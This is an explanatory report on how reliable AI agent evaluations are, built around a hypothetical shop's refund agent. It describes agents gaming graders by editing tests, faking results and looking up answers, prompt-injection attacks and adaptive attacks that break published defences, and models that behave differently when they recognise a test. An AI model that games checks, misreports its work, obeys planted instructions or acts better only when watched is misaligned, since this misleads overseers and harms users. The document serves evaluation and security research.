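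Some of the checklist's advice is easy to follow. Testers should write a program that solves every task, to prove that the tasks are solvable. They should investigate when agents fail easy tasks or pass only hard ones, and check that the agent changed nothing it was supposed to leave alone. The shop could also run its test on an agent that does nothing. If a third of the test requests are false claims, that agent will score 33%, unless passing also requires a reply telling the customer why the claim failed.

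The table lists other errors whose size researchers have measured. Zhu and colleagues report the first four, and Kirgis and colleagues collected the last two.

| Test | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | An agent could pass without resolving any task | Up to 100% for no useful work |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on vulnerable software) | Flaws that the checklist helped to find | Inflated by 33 points |
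| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Automatic tests tried too few kinds of input | Inflated by 31 points |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Faulty matching of text answers | Inflated by 5.2% |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing research) | Accepted range of numerical answers too narrow | Deflated by 17% for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| HCAST (mostly software tasks) | Scoring bug | Deflated by 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

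For a shop, inflated scores are the more dangerous error, because they may lead it to release an agent that isn't ready. On a test of hacking ability such as CVE-Bench, scores that are too low can be worse, because they understate how dangerous the agent is.

### Tests that models had already seen

OpenAI's other objection to SWE-bench Verified was that models had seen parts of it in training. The tasks come from public software projects, so the original fixes are on the internet. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The results show that the models had seen some tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

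A better clue to the size of the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task's tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included, from memory, the software version that had introduced it. The faulty test therefore lowers the score of an agent that works from the description and raises the score of one that remembers the fix.

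OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

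The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have done so because some tests were too lenient, because it guessed what the others required, or because it remembered the solutions. Much of the rise must still be real, but the final score is not a reliable measure of the share of such jobs the model can do.

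### Agents that exploit the test

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the tester implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. They divide cheating into solution contamination, where the agent gets the answer during the test, and grader gaming, where the agent satisfies the automatic check without doing the task.

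CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, used a language model to search the logs of its past evaluations for cheating, and people then confirmed every successful case. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, agents had found published answers online in 0.3% of logs. On SWE-bench Verified, they had looked up later versions of the software in 0.1% of logs, and had written code that satisfied the tests without fixing the fault in another 0.2%. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, agents cheated in 4.8% of logs, and some of them knocked out the target server by cruder means than the weakness they were supposed to exploit.

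These percentages are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases. CAISI also reports that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in the Cybench logs tried to guess the secret answer to at least one puzzle, and none succeeded. Some agents edited the tests for their own code, which had no effect because the scoring system restored the tests before grading. Failed attempts don't change a score, but a shop would want to know about them, because an agent that tries to alter its own test might also try to alter the record of a refund.

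Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) at Princeton found similar behaviour in a larger set of runs. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, they ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in total, at a cost of about $40,000. They then used a language model to search 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks. On AssistantBench, which tests web research, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the benchmark's answers online. On two scientific programming benchmarks, some agents had inserted plausible results to pass the tests.

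Kapoor and colleagues also found that a harness distributed with τ-bench leaked real test tasks to the model by including them among its worked examples. They discovered this only after they had paid for the runs, and they had to discard those results.

Agents can also fit their work too closely to the part of a test they can see. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements. The coding agents could practise on two sample cases, and the researchers tested the finished agents on six hidden ones. In 11 of 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch, the finished agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the samples. Those 11 agents, one of which contained the answers to both of its samples, averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

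Part of that gap arose because the hidden cases covered requirements that the samples left out. Wang and colleagues' five optimisation tasks, in which builders had to improve a working agent, allow a fairer comparison because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The average gain was 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. A shop that keeps adjusting its agent's instructions until the agent passes every test request should likewise expect a smaller improvement on new requests, so it should set some requests aside for a final test.

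### The configuration behind a score

Even a sound test measures a particular combination of model, harness, tools and limits. Kapoor and colleagues compared two harnesses on tasks on live websites. GPT-5 in the first harness cost $171 to run and Claude Sonnet 4 in the second cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by two points. OpenAI's models did better in the first harness, and Claude models did better in the second.

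AgentSWE illustrates how easily the effect of a harness can be overstated. GPT-5.5 built an agent to translate scientific documents once in each of two harnesses, and the products scored 21.8 and 42.8. When Wang and colleagues repeated a different task three times with GPT-5.6 Sol in one unchanged harness, the products scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.

Results also depend on the budget, since testers usually limit an agent's time, steps or text. If the limit cuts off many runs, a slightly more efficient agent finishes far more of them and so looks more capable. Kirgis and colleagues cite hacking tests in which success kept rising as the text limit grew by several orders of magnitude. But a larger budget doesn't always help. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of them.

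Missing or faulty tools tend to deflate scores. Kirgis and colleagues report that errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures in some evaluations, and that supplying a missing tool often improved performance by over 10%. Contradictory instructions can deflate scores too. Under AssistantBench's instructions, agents should leave the answer blank if they can't find it, but under one harness's instructions, they had to give an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models explained in the answer field why they had no answer, and these explanations counted as wrong answers.

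Even the model used in a test can be hard to identify. Kapoor and colleagues found that some suppliers replaced a model without changing its name, and that some resellers served compressed versions. Harnesses can change too. A note in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a major upgrade to the harness in February 2026, so a rise in scores across that date may be partly due to the new software.

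A ranking of models can therefore partly reflect which harnesses the testers could afford to try. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 runs from the Princeton leaderboard, which by then covered 54 models and 13 harnesses. Many combinations of model and harness are missing because agent tests are expensive, and adding more tasks would not fill those gaps. The shop can fill its own gap by testing the exact configuration it plans to use, with the same limits on time and cost.

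### How to check a model grader

Many of these tests use a language model to score the work, and so do the searches for cheating. Zhu and colleagues ask for evidence that such a grader is accurate, gives the same verdict each time it grades the same work, and agrees with people. They also want it to resist work written to fool it.

Simple agreement with people can be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose staff examine 1,000 refunds and find 50 failures. A grader that passes everything agrees with them 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance:

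*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the grader kept the same totals of passes and failures but assigned them at random. The table compares the grader that passes everything with one that catches 40 of the 50 failures and wrongly fails 10 good refunds.

| Grader | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
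| Passes everything | 95% | 95% | 0 | 50 of 50 |
| Catches most failures | 98% | 90.5% | 0.79 | 10 of 50 |

This grader misses one failure in five, even though its kappa of 0.79 looks good. With that miss rate, 3,000 apparently clean runs would no longer support the shop's claim of at most one failure in 1,000. The miss rate is therefore more useful than kappa for judging a claim that a system can be trusted.

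Different versions of kappa can also give different scores. The Brennan-Prediger version sets chance agreement on a yes-or-no question at 50%, and would give the grader that passes everything a score of 0.90. This version suits questions whose answers are fairly evenly spread. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used it to check its own review of benchmarks, for which two experts independently answered 30 questions about each of 46 papers. Their average score was 0.524, a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. People who judge difficult work often disagree, so a grader's agreement with people should be compared with how well those people agree with each other.

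The tester checks repeatability by grading the same records several times. This takes little effort and shows whether a grader is inconsistent, but it won't catch a mistake the grader makes every time.

The shop could measure the grader's miss rate directly by planting errors in records of correct refunds. It could change the amount in one record and remove the identity check from another, then count how many of the errors the grader catches. By the rule of three, the grader would have to catch 300 out of 300 to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of such errors. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of error the shop planted.

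Published checks of the logs a model flags often find false alarms but not missed cases. Kapoor and colleagues read a sample of the logs their model had flagged, and CAISI's staff did the same for logs flagged as successful cheating. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, the instructions to the model list known kinds of cheating, with examples of what to include and exclude, and add a category for anything else. These instructions should help the model detect more cheating, but only a check of unflagged logs would show how much it misses.

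OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro offers a more informative comparison of model and human reviewers. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Models investigated them and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. The models and the researcher classed 200 tasks as broken, and the engineers classed 249 as broken. The two groups' views of what was wrong overlapped in 74% of cases. They differed most on tests that were too lenient, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the models in only 4.1%. In this audit, the models were therefore worst at finding the faults that inflate scores. Neither group looked for faults in the tasks that the filter had passed.

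AgentSWE shows why a grader should check results as well as read code. Its model grader reviewed the code of every product built from scratch. Excluding the weakest builder, products that scored zero on the hidden cases averaged 44.2 for their code, and products that scored above zero averaged 45.8, so the code review hardly distinguished the two groups. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader for these tasks, although it was also one of the builders. Its grades may therefore be biased towards its own work, but it did not rank first as a builder.

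### Validity across 445 benchmarks

Detailed audits cover only a few famous benchmarks. In a broader review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

Of the papers, 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Definitions of the property being tested appeared in 78.2%, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about one in eight took its questions only from data that was easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score is little evidence of how well a model handles harder ones.

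The papers date from 2018 to 2024 and include many simple question-and-answer tests, so the percentages don't describe current agent benchmarks. The review also left out tests that companies released without peer review. But Zhu and colleagues found shortcomings in reporting in all ten of their agent benchmarks, which suggests that agent benchmarks have some of the same problems as the older tests.

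### Remedies and their costs

Keeping a test secret prevents models from training on it and agents from looking up the answers. In July, NIST (2026) launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that uses secret tests. Organisations can submit private data with a task, or a model to be tested, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. It hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests, but it started with three and had results for only one model. NIST's *FAQs* list the first subjects as quantum dots, genomics and events in video, so the tests don't cover tasks such as handling a shop's refunds. The *FAQs* also warn users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks.

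Some evidence suggests that keeping tasks hidden affects scores. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks but 14.9% on tasks from private commercial software, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. The drops could be due to the models' exposure to the public tasks or to the private tasks being harder. Secrecy also has a serious drawback, because outsiders can't check hidden tasks for faults as they can with SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks.

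Writing new tasks gives testers problems that models have not seen before, without the need to keep them secret permanently. DeepSWE, which Epoch AI describes, has 113 programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch and never added to the public projects. People wrote the checks by hand to accept any solution that behaves correctly, and agents work without internet access. This method addresses several faults at once, but it is slow, and with so few tasks a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. The tasks also become less useful once they are public, because models can then train on them.

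Reading logs works on existing tests and catches faults that scores don't show. For example, an agent that leaves an answer blank and one that exposes a customer's card number both get zero, and only the logs distinguish them. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading logs costs far less than running more evaluations. But there are too many logs for people to read, with 2.5 billion tokens (pieces of words) in the Princeton logs alone, so models read them instead, and how many faults the models miss is usually unknown. Logs also seldom reveal that a model remembered an answer from training.

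Publishing data lets other people find mistakes, as when four readers corrected the Princeton team's formula for consistency, but it also exposes the tasks and answers to later models. OpenAI recommends protecting published tests with passwords and adding marker text that developers can use to filter the tests out of training data. The filtering works only if every developer cooperates.

The shop's own refund requests have never been on the internet, so the shop can already use them as a hidden test, but it would still have to pay to have the answer key checked. OpenAI's two audits took at least 828 expert reviews for 138 tasks and 1,430 for 286 tasks. At five reviewers per request, checking the answers to 900 refund requests would take 4,500 reviews. Using two reviewers, and a third only when they disagree, would take at most 2,700.

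## Security tests with attackers

Suppose the shop has tested the agent on 3,000 honest refund requests without a failure, and has checked both the answer key and the grader. A fraudster can still spend an evening looking for a message that makes the agent pay a refund it shouldn't.

### Why samples of ordinary use don't measure security

The failure rate in ordinary use is an average over customers' requests, so a weakness that only one message in ten million triggers hardly affects it. But an attacker who knows about the weakness will send that message every time. Security therefore depends mostly on the worst input an attacker can find with the time, money and knowledge available.

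The rule of three fails here for the same reason. It assumes that future requests will resemble the tests. If testers try 3,000 attacks and none works, they have learned only about attacks like those, and the next attacker can try something else. Attacks can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, so every test gives a lower bound on how vulnerable the system is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) conclude that such a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

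### Who plants what, and where

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates them. Anyone who can add to that material can therefore try to give the agent instructions. The first row of the table is the shop's own case. The other rows follow scenarios from a public competition analysed in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

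| Agent | Who plants the text | Where | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | A customer | The "reason for return" box | A refund to a different card |
| Email assistant | The sender of a marketing email | The body of the email | To keep the user from seeing a contract deadline |
| Coding agent | A contributor to a software project | A comment or settings file | A hidden way into the finished program |
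| Agent that operates a screen | An advertiser | An advertisement or sidebar | An approval the user would not have given |

Researchers call an injection direct when the attacker is the person talking to the agent, and indirect when it reaches the agent through a document, web page or tool. Users often don't notice an indirect injection when it happens. In the email case, the assistant marks the deadline message as read and leaves it out of a summary that otherwise looks normal.

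### Fixed attacks in a simulated workplace

AgentDojo, an early test of this kind from researchers at ETH Zurich, simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and encounters planted text with instructions for a second, malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

The attacks are fixed in advance, like the phishing emails in ShellBench's workspaces, so anyone can repeat the test cheaply on a new model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a study by the US institute CAISI first published in January 2025, used fixed attacks to test an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The strongest ready-made attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI's staff also had to repair several faults in the scenarios and added malicious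 tasks missing from the original set, such as sending copies of all of a user's files to a stranger.

### Attacks written for the system under test

In the same study, staff from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model to test how much the 11% depended on the attacks being old. They developed the new attacks on a random part of the workspace tasks and measured them on the rest. The strongest succeeded 81% of the time.

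The model had not changed between the two measurements, so a business that chose it for its 11% result would have been badly misled. The new attacks also worked on tasks the testers had kept aside and in the other three settings, so they were not simply fitted to the practice tasks. A real attacker might therefore succeed without knowing much about the office he is attacking.

### Attackers who study the defence

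Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Some add warnings to the model's instructions, others train the model on known attacks, and others use a separate detector or a check meant to be secret from the attacker. The 12 include defences against injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content for themselves.

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers, which change their methods to suit the defence. In the automated versions, a program proposed attacks, scored the results and revised the most promising ones, with no tight limit on computing power. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. The study used the definition of success from each defence's original test, so the success rates can't be used to rank the defences.

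More than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported success rates near zero. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the reported rate was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the adaptive search raised it to 96%. Against two defences that reword or mark up the model's instructions, the rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. The most resistant detector let through 71% of attacks. Against MELON, which runs the agent twice and compares its actions, an attack program succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% of the time with information about how it worked.

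These attackers had advantages that a fraudster would lack. Against the detectors, for example, the program could see how confident the detector was in each verdict and adjust. Nasr and colleagues defend this access as standard practice in security, where testers assume that the attacker knows the design. A fraudster's lack of such access is also less reassuring because people with limited feedback broke every defence they faced. On a selected set of scenarios, people collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A company that tests only with automated attacks will therefore probably miss weaknesses that people would find.

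### Open competitions with prizes

Competitions recruit many human attackers at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with a prize fund of $171,800. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. An attempt succeeded if it made the agent break a stated rule of its job, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. Automated judges assessed each claimed success, and participants could appeal to experts from the British and American institutes.

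Every model failed repeatedly, and attackers succeeded in all 44 scenarios. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the paper reports 12.7% because it counts sessions, each of which may contain many attempts. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the gap was wider, with rates of 36.8% and 4.2%. A shop that tests its agent only with direct attacks in the chat window is therefore testing the easier defence.

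Dziemian and colleagues analysed a later competition that covered only indirect injection. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). All the models have since had successors.

Attacks were harder to pull off here because, in most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and give no sign of it in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official attack success rate. The 16% is the relevant rate for the shop if nobody reads the refund agent's replies before the money goes out.

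The 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 describes how hard it was to find a working attack. It represents about 60 successes in 12,000 attempts, with successes in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Many of those attempts were clumsy, and participants abandoned most of them. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks, those that had beaten the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. Once a fraudster finds a working attack, it may therefore succeed against the shop closer to 50% of the time until someone notices.

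Attacks that succeed against one model can also work on others. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes of wording, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This weakens the case for using a second model to check the first, since the same attack may work on both.

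Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so they probably succeeded more often per attempt than strangers attacking a live system would. As in other tests, the rates are still only a lower bound on what the best attack could achieve. Each attacker also had only one turn and could not build up a deception over several exchanges.

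### How the number of attempts changes the figure

If each of an attacker's attempts has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is pass@*k* applied to the attacker, and it is the right measure here because a fraudster needs only one refund to go through.

Real attempts are not independent, so a single-attempt rate doesn't reliably predict the long-run figure. The table compares measured results with those expected if attempts were independent. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from a Gray Swan benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic tested without its extra safeguards. The last row is from CAISI's hijacking study.

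| System | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five malicious tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | over 99.9% |

The measured figures are lower because attacks succeed almost immediately in some scenarios and keep failing in others, much as the split agent always fails the same tasks.

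The number of attempts a test should allow depends on how hard it is for an attacker to try again after failing. If an attacker can easily open a hundred accounts and file a hundred claims, the test should allow at least a hundred attempts. If the shop closes an account after one suspicious claim and requires a verified address to open another, ten may be realistic. The shop can therefore improve its security without changing the model, by making it harder to try again.

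### Usefulness and permissions

An agent that refused every refund would pass every test described so far, so a security score means little without also measuring how much legitimate work the agent still completes with its defences on. The AgentDojo benchmark measured both, according to *AgentDojo*, Inspect Evals' documentation for a version that testers can run.

Two models can also get similar security scores while responding to attacks very differently. Reco, a security vendor, found nearly identical safety scores for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, which usually explained what it had refused and why. An empty response may be adequate for an attack, but it would leave a customer whose honest message resembles an attack without a refund or an explanation.

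Detectors have the same problem on a larger scale because attacks are rare. Suppose ten of the shop's 3,000 monthly requests are attacks, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 2% of honest requests. It would stop nine attacks and about 60 honest requests. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked like routine business notes, which a detector could catch only by flagging many more harmless messages. They still think detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

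Success rates also need weighting by what the agent is allowed to do. CAISI's average of 57% gives equal weight to five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom for them. The theft succeeded less often than most of the others but would do far more damage. Agents were easily induced to download and run a malicious program, which is serious because it lets the attacker launch other attacks.

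Limiting an agent's permissions can matter more than making its model harder to fool. If the payment tool sends money only to the card that paid for the order, the fake note from head office has no effect even if the agent believes it. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke all tried to make the model resist attacks or to detect malicious text, and none limited what the agent's tools could do. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that restrict agents' capabilities and keep untrusted text from influencing what they do next. Such limits also have a drawback, because the shop's staff would have to handle refunds for customers who have closed the card they paid with.

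### Figures from 2026

The clearest like-for-like comparison from 2026 is between two Anthropic models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, released in July. In Anthropic's own tests of agents that browse the web, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

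No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but by the rule of three, that result is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, even if future attackers were no better than Anthropic's. The result also applies only to Opus 5 inside Anthropic's own software.

The 2.0% after 15 attempts isn't directly comparable with the 33.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 after 10, because the attacks were different. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on the benchmark that grew out of the spring 2025 competition, while Gray Swan's newer test consists of indirect injections. Some of the fall must be due to better models, but how much can't be determined from these two figures.

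Results for a single model also vary with the environment it works in. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen, attackers broke through in 57.1% of cases within 200 attempts, even with safeguards on. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) describes a similar pattern in OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6, with few failures against direct attacks and more when the attack arrived through tools. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures can't be used to rank the two companies because the tests used different attacks.

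Newer models don't improve in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test reported. But it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Among the models compared, it helped most readily with legitimate security work and refused malicious requests least often, which again shows the trade-off between usefulness and security.

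Government institutes have published less to help buyers compare current models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that models differed sharply in the later competition and that more capable models were not always safer. In separate tests, CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American models.

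### Attacks that spread between agents

All these tests attack one agent at a time. Agents increasingly read one another's messages, so a hijacked agent can pass the planted instruction on, and Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research on injections that copy themselves from agent to agent. Whether such an attack spreads depends on its success rate multiplied by the number of agents each victim contacts, so a rate that looks safe for one agent may not be safe for another. At 2%, a refund agent that writes to ten others will usually infect none of them, but a newsletter agent that writes to 200 will infect four on average, and the attack will grow.

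Evidence from realistic groups of agents consists mainly of case studies. In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers tested agents with impersonation, planted text and other pressures, and described eleven cases. In one type, agents passed libellous material to each other. A single case is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but eleven selected cases can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. Agents that inspect other people's work are also vulnerable. The AI Now Institute describes an attack in which code took control of the agent that was supposed to check it for dangers.

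### Real security or practice on known attacks

Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully", in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. A year earlier, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that no agent was secure against these attacks. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. These statements are compatible, since an attack can become much harder without becoming impossible. The disagreement is over how much of the measured improvement would hold against a new attacker.

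The sceptics have good reasons. Gray Swan gave AI companies the attacks that had succeeded against their own models and against open-weight models. This helps the companies fix weaknesses, but they may also have trained later models on attacks much like those in the test. VentureBeat reports outside tests in which attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 89% of the time at first and less than 1% of the time within two weeks of patching. OpenAI may have fixed the underlying weakness that quickly, or it may have blocked only those particular attacks.

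An attack success rate of zero in a company's own tests has also failed to hold up elsewhere. VentureBeat describes Claude Opus 4.5 as completely resistant in Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a screen. In the open competition, attackers succeeded in 1.1% of their attempts on the same model in that setting, a higher rate than when it used other tools. The scenarios differed and the organisers had switched off the model's step-by-step thinking, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the difference is what one would expect if outsiders try attacks that a company's testers don't.

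The same competition provides the best evidence that some of the progress is real. Participants could invent new attacks, they didn't know which model they faced, and most models attracted similar numbers of attackers. Attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5. Training on old attacks alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, because participants could change their methods. Training can evidently make a model much harder to attack. None of the evidence shows that it can make a model immune, and the results of Nasr and colleagues are a strong reason to distrust any defence that has been tested only against fixed attacks.

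An organiser could measure the progress more directly by entering an old model and its successor in the same new competition, with their names hidden and equal prizes for breaking either. The organiser could then compare how many hours skilled people take to find the first working attack on each model, to see how much harder the newer one is to break. Gray Swan plans to keep running competitions with new scenarios, which would make this comparison possible.

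For the shop, too, the effort attackers have spent is a better basis for a security claim than a percentage. The shop could hire a few experienced attackers, tell them how the agent and its defences work, and offer a prize for any refund that reaches the wrong person. If they fail, the shop can state who tried, for how long and with what knowledge. It can also state the most a successful attacker could take in a day before the payment limits stop further refunds. It would have to repeat the test whenever it changes the model or someone publishes a new kind of attack.

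## Whether systems behave the same when they can tell they are being tested

Even when nobody is attacking it, the refund agent might open the records of customers who haven't written in, or tell someone their money is on its way when the payment has failed. Conduct tests look for such behaviour, but a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use. Tests of skill mostly don't have this problem.

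*Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model can do worse than its best on a programming test but can rarely exceed its ability, while on a safety test it can easily look safer than it is. A model can also look less safe than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

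Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The term doesn't necessarily imply intent to deceive. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to adjust its behavior during tests from training text about people who do the same in exams and interviews.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are different. Each needs to be measured separately.

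### Telling a test from real use

Researchers usually show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. In an early study, Needham and colleagues (2025) did this with nine models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored each model by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Li and colleagues report that the best scores in that study were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts.

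Li and colleagues built a newer version with 746 transcripts and 12 models. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of "evaluation" answers. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a higher AUROC than the same company's older models.

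Whether a model says a transcript comes from a test depends on how it is asked. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind transcripts from GDPval and a small version of SWE-bench, it almost always said that someone wanted a practical task done, but when they asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually said a test. Results also depend on which model wrote the real transcripts. All the models rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by other models, by enough to change the ranking.

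Models probably notice less unprompted than when asked directly, so Li and colleagues treat scores from direct questions as an upper bound. This holds only if models answer honestly, which the researchers did not test.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look there for signs that it recognizes a test, without asking the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an evaluator. The researchers took the average difference in internal activity between the two as a direction and measured where new prompts fell along it. In all six open-weight models they tested, this measurement separated real chats from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7 at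 the layer where it worked best.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* challenges such findings, reporting that these detectors respond overwhelmingly to the structured formats of benchmarks and fail on free-form prompts. A model that behaves better whenever a prompt looks like an exam will score too well, whether it recognises the test or only reacts to the format. If it only reacts to the format, though, changing the format might be enough to fix the test.

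### Saying so

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so testers can count how often the reasoning mentions a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared this count with two other measures for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The last column shows the count of "metagaming", or reasoning about how the model is overseen or scored.

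| GPT-5.2 transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests of covert misbehaviour | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests that tempt a model to fake success | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

A separate copy of GPT-5.2 identified every transcript in the bottom row as a test, but the model under test had mentioned being tested in only 1.2% of them. A tester who counted only these mentions would have concluded that the model almost never noticed the tests.

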